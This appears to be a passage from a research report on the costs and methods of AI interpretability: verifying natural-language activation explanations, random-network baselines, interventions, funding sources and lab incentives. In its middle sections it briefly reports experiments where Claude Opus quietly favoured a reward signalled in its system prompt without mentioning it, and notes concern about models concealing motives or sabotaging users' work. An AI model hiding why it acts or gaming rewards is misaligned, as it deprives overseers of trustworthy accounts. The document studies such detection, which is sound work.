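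Running a probe on Gemma while it generated the 962 billion tokens would cost about $5,500, assuming the 4.8% slowdown and pricing the tokens at Gemma's reading speed. Running an NLA on every token would cost at least $52 million.

The probe is this cheap only if it runs at the same time as the model. Testing a new question afterward means running all the text through Gemma again, which costs $108,000. Saving one layer's activations in advance would avoid the rerun, but as with dictionary training, renting the storage pays off only if the team reuses the data about four times a month.

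## What it costs to check an explanation

A model can write a label or an NLA's paragraph for a fraction of a cent. Checking whether it is true can cost about as little or take months of a researcher's time, depending on how certain a team wants to be.

### Why a fluent explanation can be false

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that an NLA's reconstruction score tests only whether the text has enough information to identify the activation, so a false description can score well. Similarly, "the man drinking a martini" can identify the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

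In an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, Claude was told to make every statement false in the summaries that start an NLA's training. The NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, which started from honest summaries. Yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible, meaning wrong about the text. The normal NLA wasn't much better, with only 21% of its statements plausible before reinforcement learning and 7.6% afterward.

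This is partly because even the false summaries nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. An NLA whose summaries covered only the last token had an FVE of 0.67, so the rest of an explanation seems to matter little for reconstruction. False details may also help if they vary regularly with the text, because the reconstructor can learn which mistakes go with which texts. Training does remove padding. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training rounds. The experiment used a fifth of the usual number of documents, so results may be less extreme for better-trained NLAs.

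The public NLA for Gemma 3 27B has a similar problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares each individual claim in that NLA's explanations with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76.3% of the claims. For the public Qwen2.5-7B NLA the figure was 92.6%, which matches the experiment above. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

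A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true. For example, an NLA might correctly report that the model suspected it was being tested, even if nothing in the text suggests this. Accuracy also varies by type of claim. For Anthropic's NLA on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details.

It is unclear whether more training makes NLAs produce more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat on Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They propose a different reward, based on how well the reconstructor can use the explanation to remove noise from an activation. This kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the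 growth in unsupported claims.

### Comparing the explanation with the text

The cheapest check is to give a second model the source text and the explanation, and ask which of the explanation's claims the text supports. Assuming the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 400, one check costs less than a tenth of a cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about 2 cents with a frontier model. A person would need over three minutes, which would cost about $8.50.

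A vague explanation can easily pass this check. Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones throughout an NLA's training. One test text was an announcement for a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but not very informative.

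Using the same reward for only the last 50 rounds worked much better. Accuracy improved substantially and the text became only slightly vaguer, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. At frontier rates, judging those 50 rounds would cost about $145, assuming 2,000 input tokens per call. Adding the cost of a tenth of the original reinforcement learning brings the total for Gemma to about $320.

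Some evidence supports the advice to look for themes that recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared earlier. For Gemma, ten readings cost a twentieth of a cent in compute. But the readings come from one verbalizer and nearly the same context, so the same mistake can recur across them. The result also covers only claims about the text, not about what the model is thinking.

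Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried deleting single claims and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Even a completely accurate explanation may contain nothing that a reader couldn't get from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether the verbalizer needs the studied model's activations. On some tasks it can do as well with only the original input, so high scores on those tasks are not evidence that a method reads activations.

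A partial reply is Bazzani and Mossing's finding that Qwen3-8B usually guessed facts about writers and books better from explanations of its own activations than from the text. They removed documents that gave the answer away, and the result held for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. So the activations contained something that Qwen couldn't report from the text when asked, although a stronger reader could. A team needs only a second set of answers to run this comparison.

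### Predicting what the model does

A good explanation should also help someone predict things they haven't seen. Scoring tests this for labels. To test it for NLAs, Lek and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answer questions from the explanation alone. Given the Gemma NLA's explanations, it picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 98.2% of the time. Most of this NLA's claims lacked support, so the test can show that an explanation contains useful information but not which parts to believe.

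A stricter test is to predict how the model's behavior will change when someone edits the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline for this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It wrongly claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. One explanation is that the parameter names misled it, in which case renaming them should remove the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

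An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 designed and ran these experiments. A thorough investigation, with 10 to 15 experiments per behavior, cost about $1.90: $0.20 to find the behavior, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for five judgments of whether the experiments supported the conclusion. A lighter version cost $0.90. These prices exclude running Gemma, which would add at most $0.10. A person costs $37.50 at the 15 minutes per guess assumed earlier.

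Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured results to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change Gemma's behavior. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE didn't improve its estimates. Across all the settings they tried, the tools changed AUC by −0.012 to +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

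The tools' output almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The NLA's explanations explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior. A reader who sees "parameter names" and "range" in an explanation still has to guess that one led to the other.

This is a serious result for anyone who wants to use verbal explanations as evidence about causes, but it has limits. All the behaviors had causes that a team could isolate by editing the prompt, without interpretability tools. Those tools are most useful where a prompt edit can't isolate the cause, as with an unstated suspicion of being tested. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the tools from changing activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment.

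### Comparing with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of comparisons involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods fail similarly, because they produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

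Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE. On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider on the smaller models. As a control, they replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, and the scores fell to about chance.

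The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, which made them easy to describe and score. Text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most passages, and multiplying it by random numbers seems to preserve that sparsity. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, but the average score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, but that a high average score isn't enough to prove it.

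A team can run the same test on Gemma 3 27B for about $32. Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens per SAE. Running that many tokens through a randomized Gemma costs about $11, training one wide transcoder on them costs about $4, and labeling and scoring 100 features costs about $1. A fair comparison requires repeating these steps on the real Gemma, which doubles the cost.

Some random comparisons need no new dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests rotating a layer's activations at random, randomizing one block of the network, or shuffling the labels of the examples. If the real result beats all B random versions, the p-value is

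p = 1 / (B + 1)

Twenty versions are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Running a million tokens through Gemma 20 times costs about $2.30, so computing cost is rarely a good reason to skip this check.

The critique calls the comparison with a random network "a low bar" because it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the real network. If two groups of neurons can each produce the same answer, one researcher may find the first group and another the second, and both explanations will beat a random network. When the evidence can't distinguish between explanations, the critique recommends reporting all of them.

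According to the critique, many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limiting the size of probes, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to the objection that better methods will solve the problem without more statistics. The critique exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, which fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice to use NLAs for ideas and confirm those ideas with other methods.

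### Intervening on the activation

An intervention tests whether the model actually uses what an explanation describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. At the end of the line, before Opus had written any more, the NLA's explanation mentioned "rabbit". To test whether this was a plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference, Δ, to the model's own activation h:

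h → h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α, the strength of the intervention, was 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

The rhyme test also has a weakness. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made "mouse" more likely whether or not Opus had planned a rhyme. In another test, a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence, because the edit didn't insert the answer. But the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it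 through the public API.

The computing for Gemma would cost a few cents. If a researcher needs two hours to choose the edit, run a random control and read the results, the check costs $300.

A failed intervention doesn't always refute an explanation, because other parts of the network can compensate for the part the researcher removed. A successful intervention can also mislead if it activates a path the model doesn't normally use. Evidence from a different method therefore helps. In one audit, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without comment. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this, since features for "ends in 91" had more influence on the reply than those for the tool's result. Reading a graph costs $150 to $300, so this check costs no more than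 the intervention.

### The Russian replies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several kinds of checks to find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language.

One test counted the languages that the NLA's explanations mentioned in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before Opus used it, but almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This ruled out a general tendency of the NLA to mention foreign languages. The explanations suggested that Opus had come to believe the user was a native speaker of that language writing in English.

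The mention of vodka in one prompt does not seem to explain why Opus replied in Russian. "Russian" appeared in the explanations before the word "vodka" did, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

The belief was persistent and had little basis in the prompts, so the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, Opus would have learned to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this kind.

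Finding the examples strongly supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove that they caused the behavior. The conclusive test would be to retrain the model without them, which costs far more than any other check on this case. Anthropic could search for the examples only because it had the training data.

The researchers may not have needed the NLA to find the hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior to older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for their five best guesses. Claude Opus 4.1 put faulty training data of this kind first in 9 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 put it first in 3 of 10 and in its top three in 6. A list of five guesses costs about a cent and a half at frontier rates. But it would not have shown the researchers how early Opus formed its belief about the user, which is what made them suspect the data.

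Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always guess the approximate cause of a strange behavior within 10 to 100 attempts. If they are right, guesses are already nearly free, and most of the cost is in finding out which one is correct. If prompt edits were enough to test them, checking 100 guesses at $1.90 each would cost $190. Prompt edits would not have been enough in this case, because the cause was in the training data.

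### Proof

Every check so far uses a sample of texts, so an explanation could still fail on the next one. A proof covers all possible inputs of a given kind. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Each bound guarantees that a model is right on at least a certain share of all lists.

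The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof has to use an explanation, such as that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can then check how much more strongly the model attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and assume the worst case for everything it doesn't compute.

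Because of those worst-case assumptions, a shorter proof usually guarantees less. For example, a hypothetical model that is right 99% of the time might get a guarantee of only 60%. A more accurate explanation relies less on these assumptions, so it gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. The length and the bound together measure how good the explanation is, regardless of how fluently it is written.

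The method is far from working on Gemma 3 27B. Even ten-token prompts allow about 10⁵⁴ possible inputs, so checking them all is impossible. A compact proof would have to allow for the worst effect of everything the explanation leaves out, including whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues found that many small unexplained errors compounded into a serious problem even in their tiny models. Assuming one proof takes a researcher three months, it costs $75,000. AI could reduce that labor, but the bound would stay loose until someone had a better explanation.

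### Cost per confirmed finding

The formula for an agent's cost per success also works for single explanations. If c is now the cost of a candidate explanation, v the cost of a perfect check and q the share of candidates that are true, then

cost per confirmed finding = (c + v) / q

The table assumes that a candidate costs $1. It compares the $1.90 prompt experiments, a $300 intervention, and a sequence that uses the intervention only on candidates that pass the prompt experiments.

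| Share true | Prompt experiments | Intervention | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6 | $602 | $340 |
| 25% | $12 | $1,204 | $413 |
| 5% | $58 | $6,020 | $998 |
| 1% | $290 | $30,100 | $3,920 |

The $1.90 is published, but the other prices and the shares are assumptions. A share of 25% is close to the proportion of the Gemma NLA's claims that the source text supported, but claims about causes could be true more or less often. The first two columns of prices assume a perfect check. In the last column, the prompt experiments pass 90% of true candidates and 10% of false ones, and only the intervention is assumed to be perfect.

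With those error rates, the prompt experiments alone would be risky when few candidates are true. If a check passes a share s of true candidates and a share f of false ones, then

share of passing candidates that are true = q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × f)

If 50% of candidate explanations are true, 90% of those that pass a cheap check are true. If only 5% are true, that figure falls to 32%, and if only 1% are true, it falls to 8%. A cheap check is still very useful when few candidates are true, but mainly for deciding which ones deserve an expensive check.

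Cheaper explanations barely reduce these totals. When a quarter of the candidates are true, halving the price of a candidate from $1 to 50 cents saves $2 per confirmed finding, while doubling the share that are true saves $602 if every candidate needs an intervention. If the $320 of extra accuracy training doubled that share for Gemma's NLA, it would pay for itself with the first confirmed finding. This assumes that the training improves claims about causes as much as claims about the text, and that the NLA doesn't become more accurate just by writing things too vague to be worth confirming.

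## Who pays for interpretability

Answering a hundred questions about Gemma 3 27B costs $300,000 if people do all the work. A university group would need a substantial grant to pay for that. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $300,000 every two minutes. Whether the work gets done therefore depends less on its price than on who has a reason to pay and who has access to the model.

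### What the AI companies disclose

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it publicly filed to sell shares on the stock market. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, a little over half of its operating costs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These totals cover the entire company and don't show interpretability separately. The compute figure includes chips used to serve customers as well as those used for research.

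A better clue comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post which proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20. If Anthropic counts interpretability as safety work, this sets an upper limit:

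interpretability compute ≤ 6% × research share × total compute

The research share is the part of all compute that goes to research and development. With total compute at $10 billion a quarter, the limit is:

| Research share of compute | Safety compute per quarter | Share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $150 million | 0.9% |
| 50% | $300 million | 1.7% |
| 100% | $600 million | 3.4% |

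The 6%, the $10 billion and the $17.5 billion are published figures. The research shares are assumptions, and so is treating one week in July as typical of the quarter. On these inputs, computing for interpretability is between almost nothing and 3.4% of Anthropic's spending, and probably much closer to the bottom of that range. The top of the range, about $600 million, would be enough at $3 per GPU-hour to repeat the first Gemma Scope more than 4,000 times in a single quarter.

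Compute is also a poor measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Staff costs would be more informative, but the best public evidence of the team's size is the author lists on its papers, which can include people from other teams. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) had about two dozen authors. At the assumed $300,000 a year each, they would cost $7.2 million, or 0.01% of what Anthropic now spends in a year. Even 200 people at five times that pay would add only 0.4 percentage points to the upper limit.

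Less is public about the other two large labs. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose accounts don't list the cost of individual research teams. In August 2024, Google DeepMind described its interpretability researchers as a subteam of its AGI safety and alignment team. The paper on the first Gemma Scope has ten authors, and the project used about $135,000 of compute at the prices assumed in this report, so even an influential release doesn't necessarily need a large budget.

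OpenAI hasn't published accounts like Anthropic's, although Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that investors expect it to go public next year. Its promises of resources can mean little. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, that would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024 and published the team's dictionary of 16 million GPT-4 features a month later.

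### Investors and customers

Venture capital has become a second source of money. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. Less than a year later, in February 2026, the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

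Goodfire can spend the $150 million it raised, but not its valuation, which is what investors think the company is worth. Anthropic's operating expenses come to $150 million every 19 hours, but the sum is still large for interpretability research. At $300,000 per person a year, it would pay for 500 person-years of work, though Goodfire also has to pay for chips, sales staff and offices.

Customers buy tools for specific tasks rather than an understanding of a model. PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* quotes Goodfire describing a platform that draws insights from models and data, improves a model's behavior and monitors it in use. Rakuten bought a detector for personal information. Silico subscribers get a research agent for $1,000 a month. At that price, 12,500 subscribers would bring in $150 million a year before costs.

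A customer won't pay more for a probe than for the method it replaces, unless the probe is more accurate, and this limits what sellers of detectors can charge. For Gemma 3 27B, having a second copy of the model read a billion tokens costs $113, while running a probe slows the server down, which costs about $5.70. The most a seller could charge for an equally accurate probe is therefore about $107 per billion tokens. At that price, the seller would need to monitor 1.4 quadrillion tokens to earn $150 million. If the customer is satisfied with the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a monitor, which costs $17 per billion tokens, the most a seller could charge falls to about $11.

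Goodfire also sells improvements to the model itself, presumably because fixing a fault that drives away a bank's customers could be worth millions, even if the fix takes little compute. Outsiders can't tell how much of the company's revenue comes from each line of business, and investors may be paying mostly for what they hope interpretability will do in a few years.

### Charities and governments

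Philanthropic funding for interpretability is hard to separate from funding for other AI safety research, and announced totals can cover both. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, several of which involved interpretability. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for many kinds of alignment research, including interpretability.

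Anthropic's program to match its employees' donations to charity may become a much larger source of funding. Nolan reports that the program accounted for $2 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of that went to interpretability research, it would be $20 million, but there is no evidence yet that any of it will.

American public funding is easier to trace because it pays for one facility. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $9 million to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers examine and change the internal computations of large open models over the internet. NSF said at the time that academia lacked this capability. The money arrives in stages, and NSF's commitment had grown from $1.61 million at the start to $6.19 million, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks government awards.

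Adding these amounts would not give a meaningful world total. The NSF grant covers several years, Goodfire's investors paid in advance for work that may take as long, and Anthropic's 6% covers a single week. Some money would also be counted twice, since part of Anthropic's spending went to Goodfire. A figure for global spending on interpretability should be treated as unverified unless its publisher explains how they dealt with these problems.

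### The price of access to weights

Researchers can read a model's activations only if they can run its weights. The cost to an outside team depends mainly on which model it wants to study.

| Model | Access | Chips needed | Rental cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | One H100 | $26,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 16 H100s | $420,000 |
| A closed frontier model | Only with the developer's permission | | Not for sale |

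The model sizes are published. The chip counts assume two bytes per parameter and some spare memory, and the costs assume each chip runs all year at $3 an hour. A team that needs Gemma only for an afternoon can rent one chip for about $12.

Sharing makes the most difference in the second row. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models NDIF hosts. A research group working alone might use the chips for an hour a day. It would then have to pay for the other 23 hours or spend many hours setting up the model each time. If 100 groups share one copy, the chips cost $4,200 per group per year. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers access for free, with computing from a cluster at the University of Illinois, so taxpayers pay instead of the groups.

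Subsidies of this kind don't help with closed models. Outsiders can buy Claude's answers but not its activations, so they can't use dictionaries, NLAs or probes, and those terms drop out of the cost identity. They can still prompt the model, but prompting works least well when a model has learned to conceal why it does something, which is the case that worries people most.

Even with a model's weights, outsiders are at a disadvantage because the lab also has the training data. Searching that data was the quickest way to win the auditing game, and Anthropic used the same method to trace the Russian replies to their source.

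Two developments could narrow this gap. NSF and Nvidia are funding the nonprofit Ai2 to develop fully open models, which would let researchers see what a model was trained on instead of guessing. And Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This may be the only practical arrangement for a closed model. It would remove most of the cost of access, but the evaluators would depend on the company's continued permission, and those who expect to be invited back would have a reason to soften their criticism.

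### Free tools and subsidized labor

Outside researchers can do as much as they do because others have already paid for the expensive parts. Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3 are the best example. Training just the wide transcoder set for the 27B model would cost $17,700, plus $900 to $28,000 to run the model. If 50 teams would otherwise have trained their own, Google has saved them at least $930,000 in total.

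Other subsidies are smaller but just as useful. EleutherAI gives away Delphi, its labeling pipeline. Transluce spent $21,125 labeling the neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On Neuronpedia, a visitor can request a label for a feature, and everyone who looks at that feature afterward can read it. The label costs a few hundredths of a cent, so the main contribution is the engineering behind the site, which would take each research group months to do itself.

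Fellowships subsidize people in much the same way. Members of Anthropic's program led the release of the free circuit-tracing library and wrote the two posts on neurons in November 2026. The company gets research and an extended chance to evaluate possible employees, the fellows get training and access to experienced colleagues, and everyone else gets the results. This serves the field well as long as the questions that most need answering suit a fellowship that lasts only months.

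Some interpretability work has no obvious payer. For example, a pseudonymous author, inneratom-ai, tested Goodfire's neuron results on a wider range of models. Open weights made that check possible but didn't provide funding for it.

### Why a lab may pay too little

Economists expect a company to underfund research when much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a project costs c, is worth p to the lab that does it, and is worth b to each of n outside teams. It is worth doing if

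p + n × b > c

but a lab that considers only its own interest will do it only if p > c. Take the $17,700 transcoder set. If it is worth $10,000 to the lab and $2,000 to each of 50 other teams, the total benefit is $110,000 and the lab still won't build it. If it is worth $20,000 to the lab, the lab builds it anyway and the others benefit for free. So the fact that rivals can use published methods doesn't by itself prove that labs spend too little. It depends on p, which differs a great deal between kinds of work.

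For monitoring, p is large. Anthropic's earlier system for screening dangerous requests added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, and its newer system, which uses a probe, adds about 1%. The newer system saves $227 million for every $1 billion spent on running protected models, although some of the saving comes from a better classifier. Anthropic would have good reason to pay for this even if it didn't care about the rest of the field.

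Labs also need help choosing what their staff should review. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and that people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. A tool that chose those records better would be valuable immediately. Debugging and pre-release audits have private returns too, since a model that sabotages its users' work or answers English questions in Russian is bad for business.

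Much of this work is valuable to a lab even if it stays secret, and publishing it can help competitors. Labs still publish a surprising amount, partly for reputation and recruitment, but also because publishing brings in free labor. After Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their NLA for Gemma 3 27B, Lek and colleagues checked its explanations claim by claim and showed how many were unsupported. Anthropic got this expensive quality control by making the NLA public. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. Cammarata helped write OpenAI's first paper on automated labels and now publishes with Goodfire.

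The private return is smallest for replications, for tests that might expose flaws in a method the lab already uses, and for tools that work on everyone's models. A lab might fund these out of conviction, and Anthropic's legal form allows that. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but that duty doesn't set a minimum budget for such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it may be a poor guide to what the company will do, but shareholders will be entitled to ask what the research is for.

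Charities and governments get the most for their money by funding work that brings AI labs little return. A grant for a probe that Anthropic would have built anyway adds very little. The same money could keep a 405-billion-parameter model available to a hundred university groups, or pay someone to check the claims of companies that sell interpretability.

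## Whether cheap verbal explanations displace rigorous analysis

A model can write an explanation for a fraction of a cent, while testing it by intervention may take a researcher two hours and cost $300. Teams could therefore be tempted to stop at explanations. This would crowd out rigorous analysis by taking money, people or attention that it would otherwise have received. Rigorous analysis here means testing claims about a mechanism by intervention, against baselines or by proof.

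### Budgets, standards and buyers

The worry that verbal explanations will displace rigorous analysis combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Money and staff may move from testing explanations to producing them. Researchers may start to treat a plausible explanation as a finding, even if budgets stay the same. Buyers who can't tell good explanations from bad ones may stop paying for good ones.

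The claim about buyers follows the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explained why good used cars can disappear from sale. The owner knows whether a car is reliable but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

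The same could happen with explanations. Suppose a tested explanation is worth V to a buyer and an untested one U, and a share g of those on sale are tested. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay

price = g × V + (1 − g) × U

If a tested explanation costs k to produce, sellers will keep testing only while the price is at least k, which requires

g ≥ (k − U) / (V − U)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tested explanation is worth $1,000 to a buyer and costs $600 to produce, while an untested one is worth $200. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay only the average value, so sellers of tested explanations cover their costs only when at least half of the explanations on sale are tested. When untested explanations become nearly free to produce, more sellers offer them, and the tested share can fall below half. If it does, the price drops toward $200 and nobody sells tested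 explanations any more.

Much of today's market doesn't fit this model. Rakuten bought a detector for personal information and can count the names and addresses that the detector misses. An AI company with its own interpretability team can ask how the team reached a conclusion. The model fits better when a buyer needs the explanation itself. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to be able to explain. A false but plausible explanation could satisfy such a lender until someone challenged it.

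Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A seller of explanations could offer a refund if an explanation fails a test the buyer chooses. Releasing the tool publicly works similarly, since outsiders can check it, as Lek and colleagues did with the public NLA for Gemma 3 27B. There seems to be no public data on what buyers pay for tested and untested explanations, so this part of the worry is theoretical for now.

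### How cheap hypotheses can increase testing

Easier verbal explanations could instead increase rigorous analysis, because a hypothesis and a test are more useful together than separately. If hypotheses take less work to produce, a team that insists on testing them can run more tests.

Suppose a team has $30,000 to spend. A person can produce a hypothesis for $300 by reading an attribution graph for two hours, while a model can produce one for $1. The team can test every hypothesis with a $300 intervention, or it can screen them first with $1.90 prompt experiments and intervene only on those that pass. The screen passes 90% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones.

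| Source of hypotheses | Share true | Confirmed by intervention on all | Confirmed with prompt experiments first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at $300 each | 50% | 25 | 30 |
| A model, at $1 each | 25% | 25 | 73 |
| A model, at $1 each | 5% | 5 | 30 |

The $1.90 is a published cost, and everything else in the table is an assumption. In the first column of results, using the model's hypotheses lets the team run 100 interventions instead of 50, but the team confirms more findings only if those hypotheses are true more than half as often as a person's. With prompt experiments, the model's hypotheses are as productive as a person's even if only one in twenty is true. These experiments work only where changing the prompt can isolate the cause, which was not possible for the training data behind Claude's Russian replies.

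All of this assumes that the team requires explanations to be tested. A team that accepts untested explanations as results can spend the same $30,000 on 30,000 of them. The effect of a lower price on budgets therefore depends on whether the team requires testing.

More hypotheses also require stricter tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five of every 100 false hypotheses will pass by chance. This kind of error made a dead salmon seem to respond to photographs. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, that means comparing the real result with 1,999 random networks instead of about 20. Running a million tokens through 1,999 random versions of Gemma would cost about $230, and researchers could use the same set for all 100 hypotheses. The correction is affordable, but researchers have to remember to make it. *The Dead Salmons of AI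 Interpretability* notes that neuroscience also had to re-examine its methods more broadly, including through a study in which different groups reached different results from the same data and question.

When hypotheses are easy to generate, a team may also build up a growing backlog of untested ones, but that wouldn't show that testing had declined. If a laboratory goes from 20 hypotheses and 15 tests a month to 60 hypotheses and 30 tests, its testing doubles, while its backlog grows by 30 hypotheses a month instead of 5.

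### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now looks for problems that matter to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks for today's models that stand in for a larger goal.

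One reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It had spent much of 2024 on them, and in the first half of the year it mostly tried to improve reconstruction while keeping few features active. Nobody could say what use a slightly lower reconstruction error was. The proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a probe built from SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

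In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda says that the SAEs are very good at suggesting hypotheses about behavior that nobody expected. But they lose to simpler methods when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

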